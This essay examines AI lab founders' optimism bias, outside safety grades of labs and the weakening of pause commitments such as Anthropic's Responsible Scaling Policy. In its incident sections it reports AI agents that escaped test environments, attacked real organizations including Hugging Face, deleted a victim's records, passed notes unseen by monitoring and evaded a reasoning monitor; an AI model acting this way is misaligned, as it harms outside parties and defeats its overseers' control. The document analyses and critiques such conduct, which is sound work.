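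Weinstein suspected that people know their own reasons for expecting to be fine and forget that others have reasons too. In a second study, one group of students listed the factors that affected their own chances, and another group read these lists before making their estimates. Reading the lists reduced their optimism but did not remove it. AI developers are mostly in the position of students who have not seen the lists. Founders know about the tests their own lab ran and the releases it delayed, but they know their rivals mainly through products, published policies and accidents.

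Founders also feel that they control the danger. In an experiment reported in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Ellen Langer sold office workers one-dollar lottery tickets, letting some choose their ticket and handing one to the others. When she later asked them to name a selling price, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although choosing a ticket doesn't improve its odds. Unlike lottery players, AI developers have a good deal of real control over the result, but they can still overestimate how much.

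*Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (Klein and Helweg-Larsen, 2002) combined results from 27 independent samples and found that people who felt more control over an event were also more optimistic about it compared with others. The strength of the link varied with participants' nationality, student status and level of risk, and with how researchers measured the bias. This correlation does not show that feeling in control causes the optimism. Amodei may well be right that the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it, but the finding is a reason for caution about his argument, because people who see a danger as something they can control also tend to underestimate their own share of it.

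Helweg-Larsen's *Overview of Moderators* adds that feeling in control seems to change mainly people's estimates of their own risk, while the choice of whom to compare themselves with changes their estimates of the other person's risk. For a founder, control over the training process would make their own lab look safer, and comparing it with a vague picture of "careless developers" would make rival labs look more dangerous.

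### Moral superiority

A lab's safety depends partly on moral qualities, such as honesty about risks and a willingness to put other people's lives before profit. People flatter themselves more about such qualities than about most others. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) asked people recruited online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, ten each for morality, competence and sociability. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their own trustworthiness at 6.10 and the average person's at 4.30.

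It can be partly reasonable for people to rate themselves above the average person, because they know less about strangers than about themselves, and a cautious guess about a stranger falls near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay therefore calculated how large the gap should be for someone who sensibly used themselves as evidence of what others are like. That evidence deserves more weight when people describe themselves similarly. On moral traits their descriptions were very similar, with nearly everyone claiming to be honest and fair, so a consistent person would have rated the average person almost as highly as themselves.

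By this calculation, less than a tenth of the gap was justified for moral traits. Of the 270 people in the main analysis, 90% rated their own morality more favorably than was justified, compared with 81% for competence and 50% for sociability, about what chance would produce. Inflated moral self-ratings were unrelated to self-esteem, so a founder could have this bias without having a high opinion of themselves in general.

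The founders of several AI labs describe themselves in similar terms too, saying that they fear AI and intend to build it carefully. A founder who knows that their own fear is sincere has some evidence that the others are sincere as well, and should expect the labs to differ less than they seem to from the inside.

The study is a limited guide to AI labs. It treats people's descriptions of themselves as accurate, though all of them might be inflated, and a lab's precautions are easier to check than a stranger's honesty. Tappin and McKay also note that underrating strangers can be sensible if trusting a dishonest person does more harm than doubting an honest one. Founders could say the same about trusting a careless lab. But in a race, distrust also does harm, because it gives each lab a reason to cut corners.

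### Seeing bias in other people

Many people at AI labs know about these biases, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its own work might be biasing its forecasts. But knowing about a bias may not help much. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) had 91 Stanford students compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including objectivity and selfishness. Overall, 79 of them (87%) rated themselves better than average. The students then read that most people do this, and were asked how accurate their ratings had been. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too highly. Most of the rest said their ratings were accurate, and some said they had been too modest.

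Some of these students were presumably right. If about half of the 91 really were better than the typical student, around 34 of the 79 had overrated themselves, and the 19 admissions were a little over half that number. The study shows that warning people about a bias corrects only part of it, even when the warning comes immediately after the mistake.

Pronin and colleagues found in surveys that people thought they were less prone than others to biases that are hard to notice at the time, such as taking credit for successes and blaming failures on circumstances. They did not think this about procrastination or underestimating how long a task would take, because those failings eventually become obvious. Similarly, a lab may readily admit that it missed a deadline, or even that a model escaped its controls. It would find it harder to notice that it had judged its rivals unfairly, since no event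 would make the mistake obvious.

In another experiment, which more closely parallels ratings of AI safety, pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence and received made-up scores, one high and one low. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid, and in those pairs students believed that the score had influenced their partner's opinion more than their own. A lab that praises a safety index on which it leads, or finds fault with one on which it does badly, may also be letting its score influence its opinion of the index.

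### From individuals to organizations

The own-lab belief is about an organization, and people may be more modest about their group than about themselves. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) surveyed 11,050 researchers in Sweden on both kinds of judgment. They presented rules of good research practice, such as reporting methods openly, and asked how well respondents followed them compared with others in their field. They then asked how their field compared with other fields.

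About 44% of respondents said they followed the rules better than their colleagues, and fewer than 1% said worse. When they compared their field with others, 29% rated it better, 8% rated it worse, and 63% saw no difference. The average bias toward one's field was also weaker, at 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.74 toward oneself. Founders' bias toward their own company probably falls somewhere in between, because a company they created and run is closer to them than an academic discipline is to one of its members.

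Surveys of the finance industry give a misleading impression of a larger bias. In *Wall Street in Crisis* (2013), 52% of respondents thought that competitors had probably broken rules or laws to gain an edge, and 24% said this of people at their own company. In *The Street, The Bull and The Crisis* (Tenbrunsel and Thomas, 2015), a survey of American and British finance workers, 47% suspected their competitors. *Illegal activity on Wall Street still widespread* (Paton, 2015) reported that 23% suspected their own colleagues.

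These gaps could arise without bias, because each respondent has one employer and many competitors. If every firm independently has a 24% chance of wrongdoing, the chance that at least one of three competitors is guilty is 1 − 0.76³, or 56%. A founder who compares their own lab with "the others" is making the same kind of comparison. At least one of several rivals will probably be careless, even if the founder's lab is only average.

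Research on computer security is closer to the situation of AI labs, since it concerns managers judging a technical danger that their own organization is supposed to control. Rhee, Ryu and Kim (2012), in *Unrealistic optimism on information security management*, surveyed executives responsible for information systems and found that they were unrealistically optimistic about how vulnerable their organizations were. The bias was larger when they compared themselves with distant organizations that shared less information, and it was associated with a sense of control over the threats. The same researchers had earlier found this link among ordinary computer users in *I Am Fine but You Are Not* (2005). If AI labs resemble these firms, keeping safety work secret makes each lab's opinion of its rivals less reliable, and sharing it would help correct that opinion.

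This kind of optimism can also make an organization less safe. Loske, Widjaja and Buxmann (2013) found in *Cloud Computing Providers' Unrealistic Optimism regarding IT Security Risks* that cloud providers underestimated the risks to their own services, largely because they overrated their control, and that this made them less inclined to adopt security measures. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Case for Lean Cybersecurity Leadership*, security chiefs also tend to be overconfident compared with their staff, and may then fail to ask employees who know more. An AI lab convinced that it is careful could become less careful in the same ways.

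### What limited information can explain

Much of this apparent optimism may involve no faulty reasoning. Harris and Hahn's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011) shows how unbiased answers can look optimistic for purely statistical reasons. If a disease strikes 5% of people and everyone knows their own fate, 95% can truthfully call their risk below average, and on a seven-point scale the other 5% can't give ratings high enough to balance theirs. Kruger and Burrus, in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, found that people think themselves less likely than average to experience rare events of any kind, including pleasant ones. Don Moore and Paul Healy, in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), point out that people know more about themselves than about others. Suppose everyone expects an AI lab to deserve 50 out of 100 for carefulness, but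 every lab deserves 70. The founders correctly give their own labs 70. They have only weak evidence about their rivals, so they sensibly move those estimates only halfway, to 60. Each founder then rates their own lab ten points above the others, although all the labs are equally careful.

On this explanation the founders reason soundly, though in the example all of them are wrong. It also predicts that people will rate themselves below others on hard tasks. If every lab deserved 30, the founders would give their own labs 30 and their rivals 40. Pronin and colleagues mention earlier research in which people rated themselves below average at telling jokes and programming computers. Nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI safe, but founders rarely say that their rivals are better at it. They may be comparing concern and effort, which are easier than results. Leaders can be more modest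 about results. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

### At most one lab can be the safest

Arithmetic alone gives a reason to doubt the founders' confidence. At most one lab can be the safest, so if the leaders of five labs are each 90% sure that theirs is, at most 20% of them are right.

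Founders who claim only to be safer than particular rivals also cannot all be right if they make that claim about one another. If each of five labs claims to be safer than each of the other four, the twenty claims form ten contradictory pairs, so at most ten can be true.

Several labs could each be right that they are the safest if they meant different things by "safe." *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' published policies, and Anthropic scored highest for governing and treating risks while OpenAI scored highest for identifying and analyzing them. A vague standard lets each founder choose the definition that most favors their own lab. But the expected-value argument depends on the probability of a catastrophe if a given lab leads, and only one lab can have the lowest probability.

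The argument does not show which founders are wrong, and one of them may be right for good reasons. Someone who knew nothing else about five labs should give each a 20% chance of being the safest, and a founder needs evidence that the other founders lack to justify a much higher figure. Experience inside a rival lab counts as such evidence, but a founder's good intentions don't, because the other founders can see their own just as clearly. Anthropic's founders had such evidence about OpenAI in 2021, but it has become less relevant as both companies have changed, and it was never much use for judging Google DeepMind.

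### The study that nobody has published

No published study appears to have asked AI developers to compare the risk from their own lab with the risk from its rivals. The closest is *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), which reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Respondents rated how much they trusted various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 1.50 for OpenAI, 1.37 for DeepMind, 1.35 for Google, 0.58 for Facebook, and 2.08 for intergovernmental research organizations such as CERN. The published results distinguish respondents in industry from those in academia, but not a company's own employees from other respondents.

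The survey contains weak evidence that people favor their own side. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in the United States gave the American government an average of 1.08 and the Chinese government 0.14. Those who had studied in China gave the American government 1.00 and the Chinese government 1.30. These averages are rough because each comes from fewer than 30 people.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed people who worked at AI labs, among others, and they supported a list of proposed safety practices more strongly than respondents from academia or civil society did. This is a point in their favor, but the survey covered what labs should do, not which labs followed the practices.

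A direct study would ask staff at several labs, along with independent evaluators, how likely each named lab would be to cause a catastrophe if it were the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. Asking for a separate probability for each lab would avoid the problem with comparative scales that Harris and Hahn describe. An outside body would need to collect the answers anonymously, because employees might not otherwise criticize a company that pays them partly in shares. The results might look like this invented example.

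| Who answers | Risk from lab A | Risk from lab B | Risk from lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of lab A | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Staff of lab B | 18% | 11% | 26% |
| Staff of lab C | 17% | 19% | 15% |
| Independent evaluators | 17% | 20% | 26% |

Here the staff of every lab think theirs is the safest. Lab A's staff are right, according to the evaluators, but they are still biased, because they put their lab's risk at 10% when everyone else puts it at 17% or 18%.

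This error could lead them to the wrong decision. Lab A is 0.44 times as risky as its average rival by their own figures, but 0.74 times as risky by the evaluators' figures. For a lab with a 25% chance of leading and a net race effect of 10%, entry lowers the total risk only if this ratio, *k* in the break-even condition, is below 0.7. Lab A could therefore be the safest of the three labs and still raise the total risk by joining the race.

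The study would have to account for people choosing where to work. Someone who joined a lab because it seemed the safest will rate it highly without any bias. Researchers could question applicants who hold offers from two labs before they choose, and again a year later. If their opinion of the lab they joined rises relative to the one they turned down, and outside evaluators see no change in either, the job has probably influenced their judgment. Researchers could also repeat Weinstein's second study by showing half of the staff, chosen at random, a detailed account of their rivals' safety work. If this narrowed the gap between how staff rate their own lab and its rivals, ignorance of rivals would be part of the explanation.

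### Signs that separate bias from accuracy

Until someone does this study, outsiders can look for four signs that a lab's belief in its own safety is accurate.

If a lab is right that AI is safer in its hands, people with no stake in the lab should reach roughly the same conclusion when they can see the evidence. *Perception deception* shows how such a check can work. The researchers interviewed 24 employees of a financial institution, from tellers to executives, read its policies and examiners' reports, and observed its staff and buildings. They found that the executives had overestimated how secure the institution's information was. Outsiders can already rate AI labs on their published policies and some of their conduct, but a test like this would require access to the labs themselves. Outsiders would also need to agree on how much safer the lab is, because a lab can be right that it is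 safer than others and still be very wrong about the size of the difference.

*The belief changes when rivals improve.* This is easy to look for in Anthropic's case because, if its race to the top works, rivals become safer, *k* rises toward 1, and the case for having Anthropic in the lead weakens. A founder with an accurate belief would claim a smaller advantage after each success, while one protecting a favorite conclusion would keep finding new ways in which the rivals fall short. Founders could make this easier to judge by stating in advance what a rival would have to do to count as equally safe.

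If people think one lab is the safest while they work there and another is once they have moved, their opinions may depend on where they work. A single move, such as Musk's from OpenAI to xAI, proves little, because people also leave labs that have become careless. Better evidence would come from people who still rate a former employer above their present one, or from a consistent pattern among many people who have moved in different directions.

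*The belief sometimes leads a lab to step back.* A lab with a biased belief can justify speed whether it is behind (it must catch up to have influence) or ahead (it must protect its lead from careless rivals). An accurate belief should sometimes lead a lab to give up revenue or part of its lead because its own systems are not safe enough. According to Axios, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in 2026 after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a real step back, but almost any company might have paused after such an accident. It would be stronger evidence if a lab stopped because of its own doubts before anything had gone wrong, while a close rival carried on.

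## Whether labs that call themselves safer act more safely

Anthropic, which gives its own carefulness as a reason for existing, usually ranks at or near the top when outsiders grade AI companies on safety. But its lead over its closest rivals is small, and even the best grades are mediocre.

### Grades from outside the labs

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute publishes the index twice a year to put reputational pressure on companies. For the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Most of the reviewers are academics, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and one is the president of Encode, an advocacy group. They used public documents, news reports and the companies' own answers to a survey.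 On the index's scale, 4.0 is an A, 3.0 a B, 2.0 a C and 1.0 a D.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F | D |
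| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

How much safer Anthropic looks depends on which company it would displace. It scores only 0.38 points above OpenAI and 0.65 above Google DeepMind, the two companies most likely to lead in its place, but almost two points above the average of the other six. The scores therefore support the belief more strongly if the rival is xAI or DeepSeek than if it is OpenAI. Grade points are not probabilities, so nobody can convert these scores into a value for *k*, the ratio of a lab's risk to its average rival's.

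Labs whose founders worried about AI from the start seem to get better grades. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had such founders, and they take the top three places. They are also rich companies with plenty of staff to write safety policies, which may partly explain their grades. The exception is xAI, which Musk presented as a safer alternative to OpenAI. It fell from a D in the previous edition to an F.

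The best grade for existential safety, the area closest to loss of control, is a D+. Reviewers mentioned some constructive efforts by the leading companies but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also criticized the four highest-ranked companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

The 2025 evaluation of twelve companies' published safety policies also put Anthropic and OpenAI on top, each on different criteria. Both ratings rely heavily on what companies publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, instead studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It did this to see whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would pursue goals of their own inside the company. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that agents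 at all four companies, including the one with the best grade, had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but were too inept to do meaningful damage.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the August 2026 edition. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low in February to low as of July.

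The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards or to how it trained them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

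The finding that the risk was low does little to support the comparative safety premise, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is about as safe with a careless company as with a careful one. A lab's care matters most once models are strong enough to do great harm.

METR reached similar verdicts on Anthropic's other arguments, each time accepting the company's answer about the size of the risk but finding a problem in how it had judged that risk. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's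 Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing these reviews. It had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it, and it did neither.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

In 2026 several labs disclosed that their AI agents had attacked real organizations during tests of hacking ability. In the most serious case, several OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and later reported that the models had also used accounts on four other services. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging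 Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), denied that the agent had gone rogue. He thought it had cheated in order to do what OpenAI asked.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later (Willison 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI said its security team had also noticed unusual activity. But according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, OpenAI's August technical report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the attack. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

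OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on July 23, found three incidents by the next day, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. In each incident, a Claude model was supposed to attack a fictional target in an exercise without internet access. Because of a setup mistake, the model did have access, and it attacked real organizations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, continued anyway, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by publication had not noticed the attacks.

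Google's Gemini got into three companies' websites during a test in May. Google said the model had mistaken the sites for part of the exercise, had stopped in all three cases, and had "acted appropriately". *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Google disclosed the incidents in September, and only after the *Wall Street Journal* had approached it. By then, Google was one of the few leading labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

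| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Hugging Face's systems and accounts on four other services | Several organizations' systems, in four incidents | Three companies' websites |
| Who found it | Hugging Face and OpenAI's security team | Anthropic, after searching its records | Its testing contractor told it in late July |
| When the lab disclosed it | Five days after Hugging Face's announcement | Six days after finding the first three | About seven weeks after the contractor told it |

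The Anthropic and Google incidents occurred in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributes breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a single issue. (The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI test.) Because the problem came from a shared supplier, the four labs' breaches are weak evidence of which lab is the most careless. They are better evidence about openness, because the labs learned of the same issue at about the same time and Anthropic disclosed it much sooner than Google. Anthropic says it notified Irregular on July 27, so the other labs may have found out through Anthropic's search.

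### Anthropic's comparison of itself with OpenAI

In its July 30 account, Anthropic said its incidents differed from OpenAI's in four ways. It said it had found its incidents through its own review, and that its models had used a connection left open by mistake, while OpenAI's had broken out. It also described the cause as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and said its newest model had stopped when it identified its target as real.

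Anthropic's fuller assessment weakened the last two reasons. The company concluded that its models had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When its researchers reran the newest model from various points in the incident, it usually kept attacking, so they thought its decision to stop may have been luck. They also wrote that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked.

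Nine days after a rival's embarrassment, Anthropic made a comparison that favored itself, then published evidence against that comparison. The correction is a good sign, but the first account had consequences. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic also blamed the setup mistake instead of the models' goals in a letter to Congress that it later walked back.

Tests by an outside body allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because the same examiner can test rival models. In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had targeted real people and organizations during its tests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported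 that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. Anthropic had the best grade of any company in the Future of Life Institute's index.

Newer models have done better. In Anthropic's simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from newer models being more aware that they are being tested. The institute also urged caution about its own results, partly because of how it designed the tests.

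### What distorts these comparisons

A lab that searches harder for incidents will report more of them. If lab A has five incidents and finds 80% of them, while lab B has twenty and finds 5%, lab A will report four and lab B will report one. Lab A will then look four times as dangerous, although it has a quarter as many incidents.

Anthropic's search shows how much the number of incidents a lab finds depends on how hard it looks. The company first checked about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. It came across a fourth, from January 2026, while gathering records for METR in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Outsiders cannot compare this result with a rival's unless they know how thoroughly the rival searched.

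Publishing a detailed risk report exposes a lab to similar criticism. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses several problems that the August report covers, such as training a model directly on misaligned behavior and running unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A company that did the same things but published nothing would give its critics less to discuss.

Incomplete disclosure can also make a lab look safer than it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. This is a reasonable worry for a company that fears a race, but the removal prevents outsiders from seeing much of the evidence they would need to check whether the company is as careful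 as it believes.

Companies also earn higher ratings for publishing documents. Information sharing accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index, more than any other area, and Anthropic earned its best grade there. This does not explain Anthropic's lead by itself, because the order stays the same when the letter grades in the other five areas are converted to numbers and averaged (Anthropic 2.4, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8). But the reviewers had to judge those areas largely from documents too. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes, the scores do not certify how safely a company's models behave in use.

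The 2026 incidents show that behavior can diverge far from documents. Anthropic tests its models before release and publishes the results, but it admits that these tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. Its newer monitoring would have caught most of the incidents. But one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's arguments led it to treat the targets as simulated.

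Outsiders see even less of how labs use their models internally. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the labs had not necessarily been tested much for safety and that the labs had no internal safeguards in place. He thought the tests labs publish may not represent how they use their models. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," he said, according to Gioino.

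Anthropic has given METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation of its incidents, and OpenAI has brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine the attack on Hugging Face. If these reviewers ask the same questions about both companies and publish their findings, outsiders will be able to compare the companies much better than they can with grades based on documents.

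### Safer than rivals, but not necessarily safe

A lab can be much safer than its rivals and still be very dangerous. If the average rival has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful lab that halves the risk still has a 10% chance. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic, writing that a company can "be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

Defenders reply that relative safety is what matters if someone will build the technology anyway. A traveler who could stay at home would refuse a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, but should take it if the only alternative is a plane with a one-in-five chance. By this reasoning, a C+ is a good reason to prefer Anthropic to a company with an F, even though it would be a poor reason to let anyone build superintelligence.

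They can also point to decisions that cost a careful lab money. When Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, criticized Anthropic in October 2026, Amodei answered by listing the company's sacrifices. It had delayed its Mythos model, restricted its models heavily to prevent their use in making biological weapons, and refused to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The list is also Anthropic's own account, and it does not show how rivals would have acted in the same position.

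The benefit defenders promise is also smaller than it first appears. If every lab would pose a 20% risk by leading, a lab with a 25% chance of leading and no effect on its rivals could halve its own risk and lower the total risk only to 17.5%. A law that cut every lab's risk by one-eighth would achieve the same reduction.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because one would do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But its leaked 2026 draft of a federal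 law would have overridden so many state rules that Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than no federal law.

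## Whether promises to hold back survived competition

Several labs have promised to slow down, stop or help a rival in certain circumstances. Such a promise tests a lab's carefulness better than a grade does, because a lab that keeps it could lose its place at the frontier. For most of these promises, those circumstances have never arisen, and Anthropic withdrew the best-known one before they did.

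### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would settle the details case by case, but suggested a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

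OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and it is hard to see when it would. Leading labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so each can believe it will finish first. OpenAI also decides for itself which rivals are careful enough to deserve its help. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, argues that the labs race mainly because they fear one another. If so, OpenAI's leaders could keep the promise only if they came to trust a rival they had been racing out of distrust. A defender can reply that the clause's condition has not been met, since OpenAI may reasonably think it is as close to AGI as anyone.

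### Exceptions for careless rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers had similar ones, and that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

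Each exception makes sense on its own. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, withholding a similar model protects few people. But when all the leading labs have such exceptions, the least careful developer can loosen everyone's obligations, and two labs can each cite the other to justify relaxing their own commitments.

### What Anthropic said about staying behind

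Anthropic published less about staying behind the frontier than many people remember. It kept most of its capabilities research private and delayed releasing the first Claude, but it did not publish a commitment to keep its models behind those of other labs. In private, an employee reportedly spoke of staying near the frontier without leading, and one critic has written that Amodei told early investors Anthropic would not advance the frontier.

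These recollections led to a public dispute in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and reported that its largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. People who remembered a promise not to push the frontier thought Anthropic had broken it, and many employees denied this. Whether it did depends on the promise's exact wording, which nobody has produced. Claude 3 probably broke a promise never to have the best public model, but it might not have broken a promise not to advance the frontier by much, since it was a modest improvement on a model that was already a year old.

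One critic recalls asking Anthropic employees about it many times. In almost every conversation, the employees contrasted any vague assurances about capabilities with the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. They said the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it.

Anthropic no longer tries to stay behind its competitors, whatever its original intention was. In November 2026 Amodei conceded that the company had made many mistakes in balancing the influence that comes with leading against the risk of speeding up the field.

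### The 2023 commitment to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. It defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the day. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Each level required certain security measures before Anthropic trained such a model, and certain safeguards before it used or released one. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training or delay release if it became able to build models before it could meet these requirements.

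The procedure was specific:

- Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and every three months in any case.
- The tests would give a warning early, with a sixfold safety margin before the level of real concern.
- If a model set off the warning and the next level's security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyze the risk. If the danger was real, it would not resume until the security was in place.
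- If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.
- The company would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The policy made little allowance for what rivals did. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", and said it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. The main exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments, if AI could help stop the catastrophe.

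Anthropic could amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the board. But it did not present the pause as provisional. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a written response to the British government, the company said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect".

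### Nine versions in three years

By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The table draws on the list of changes in version 3.4 (2026) and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund at the think tank GovAI.

| Version | Date | Main changes that affect holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency |
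| 2.0 | October 2024 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones; the three-month testing interval becomes six months |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | It drops the promise to define each new level before building models of the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | It drops the general commitment to pause and adds terms that depend on competitors |
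| 3.1 | April 2026 | It states that it may consider pausing in other cases too |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | It revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | It revises the threshold for automated research; at least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff, see the full risk reports |

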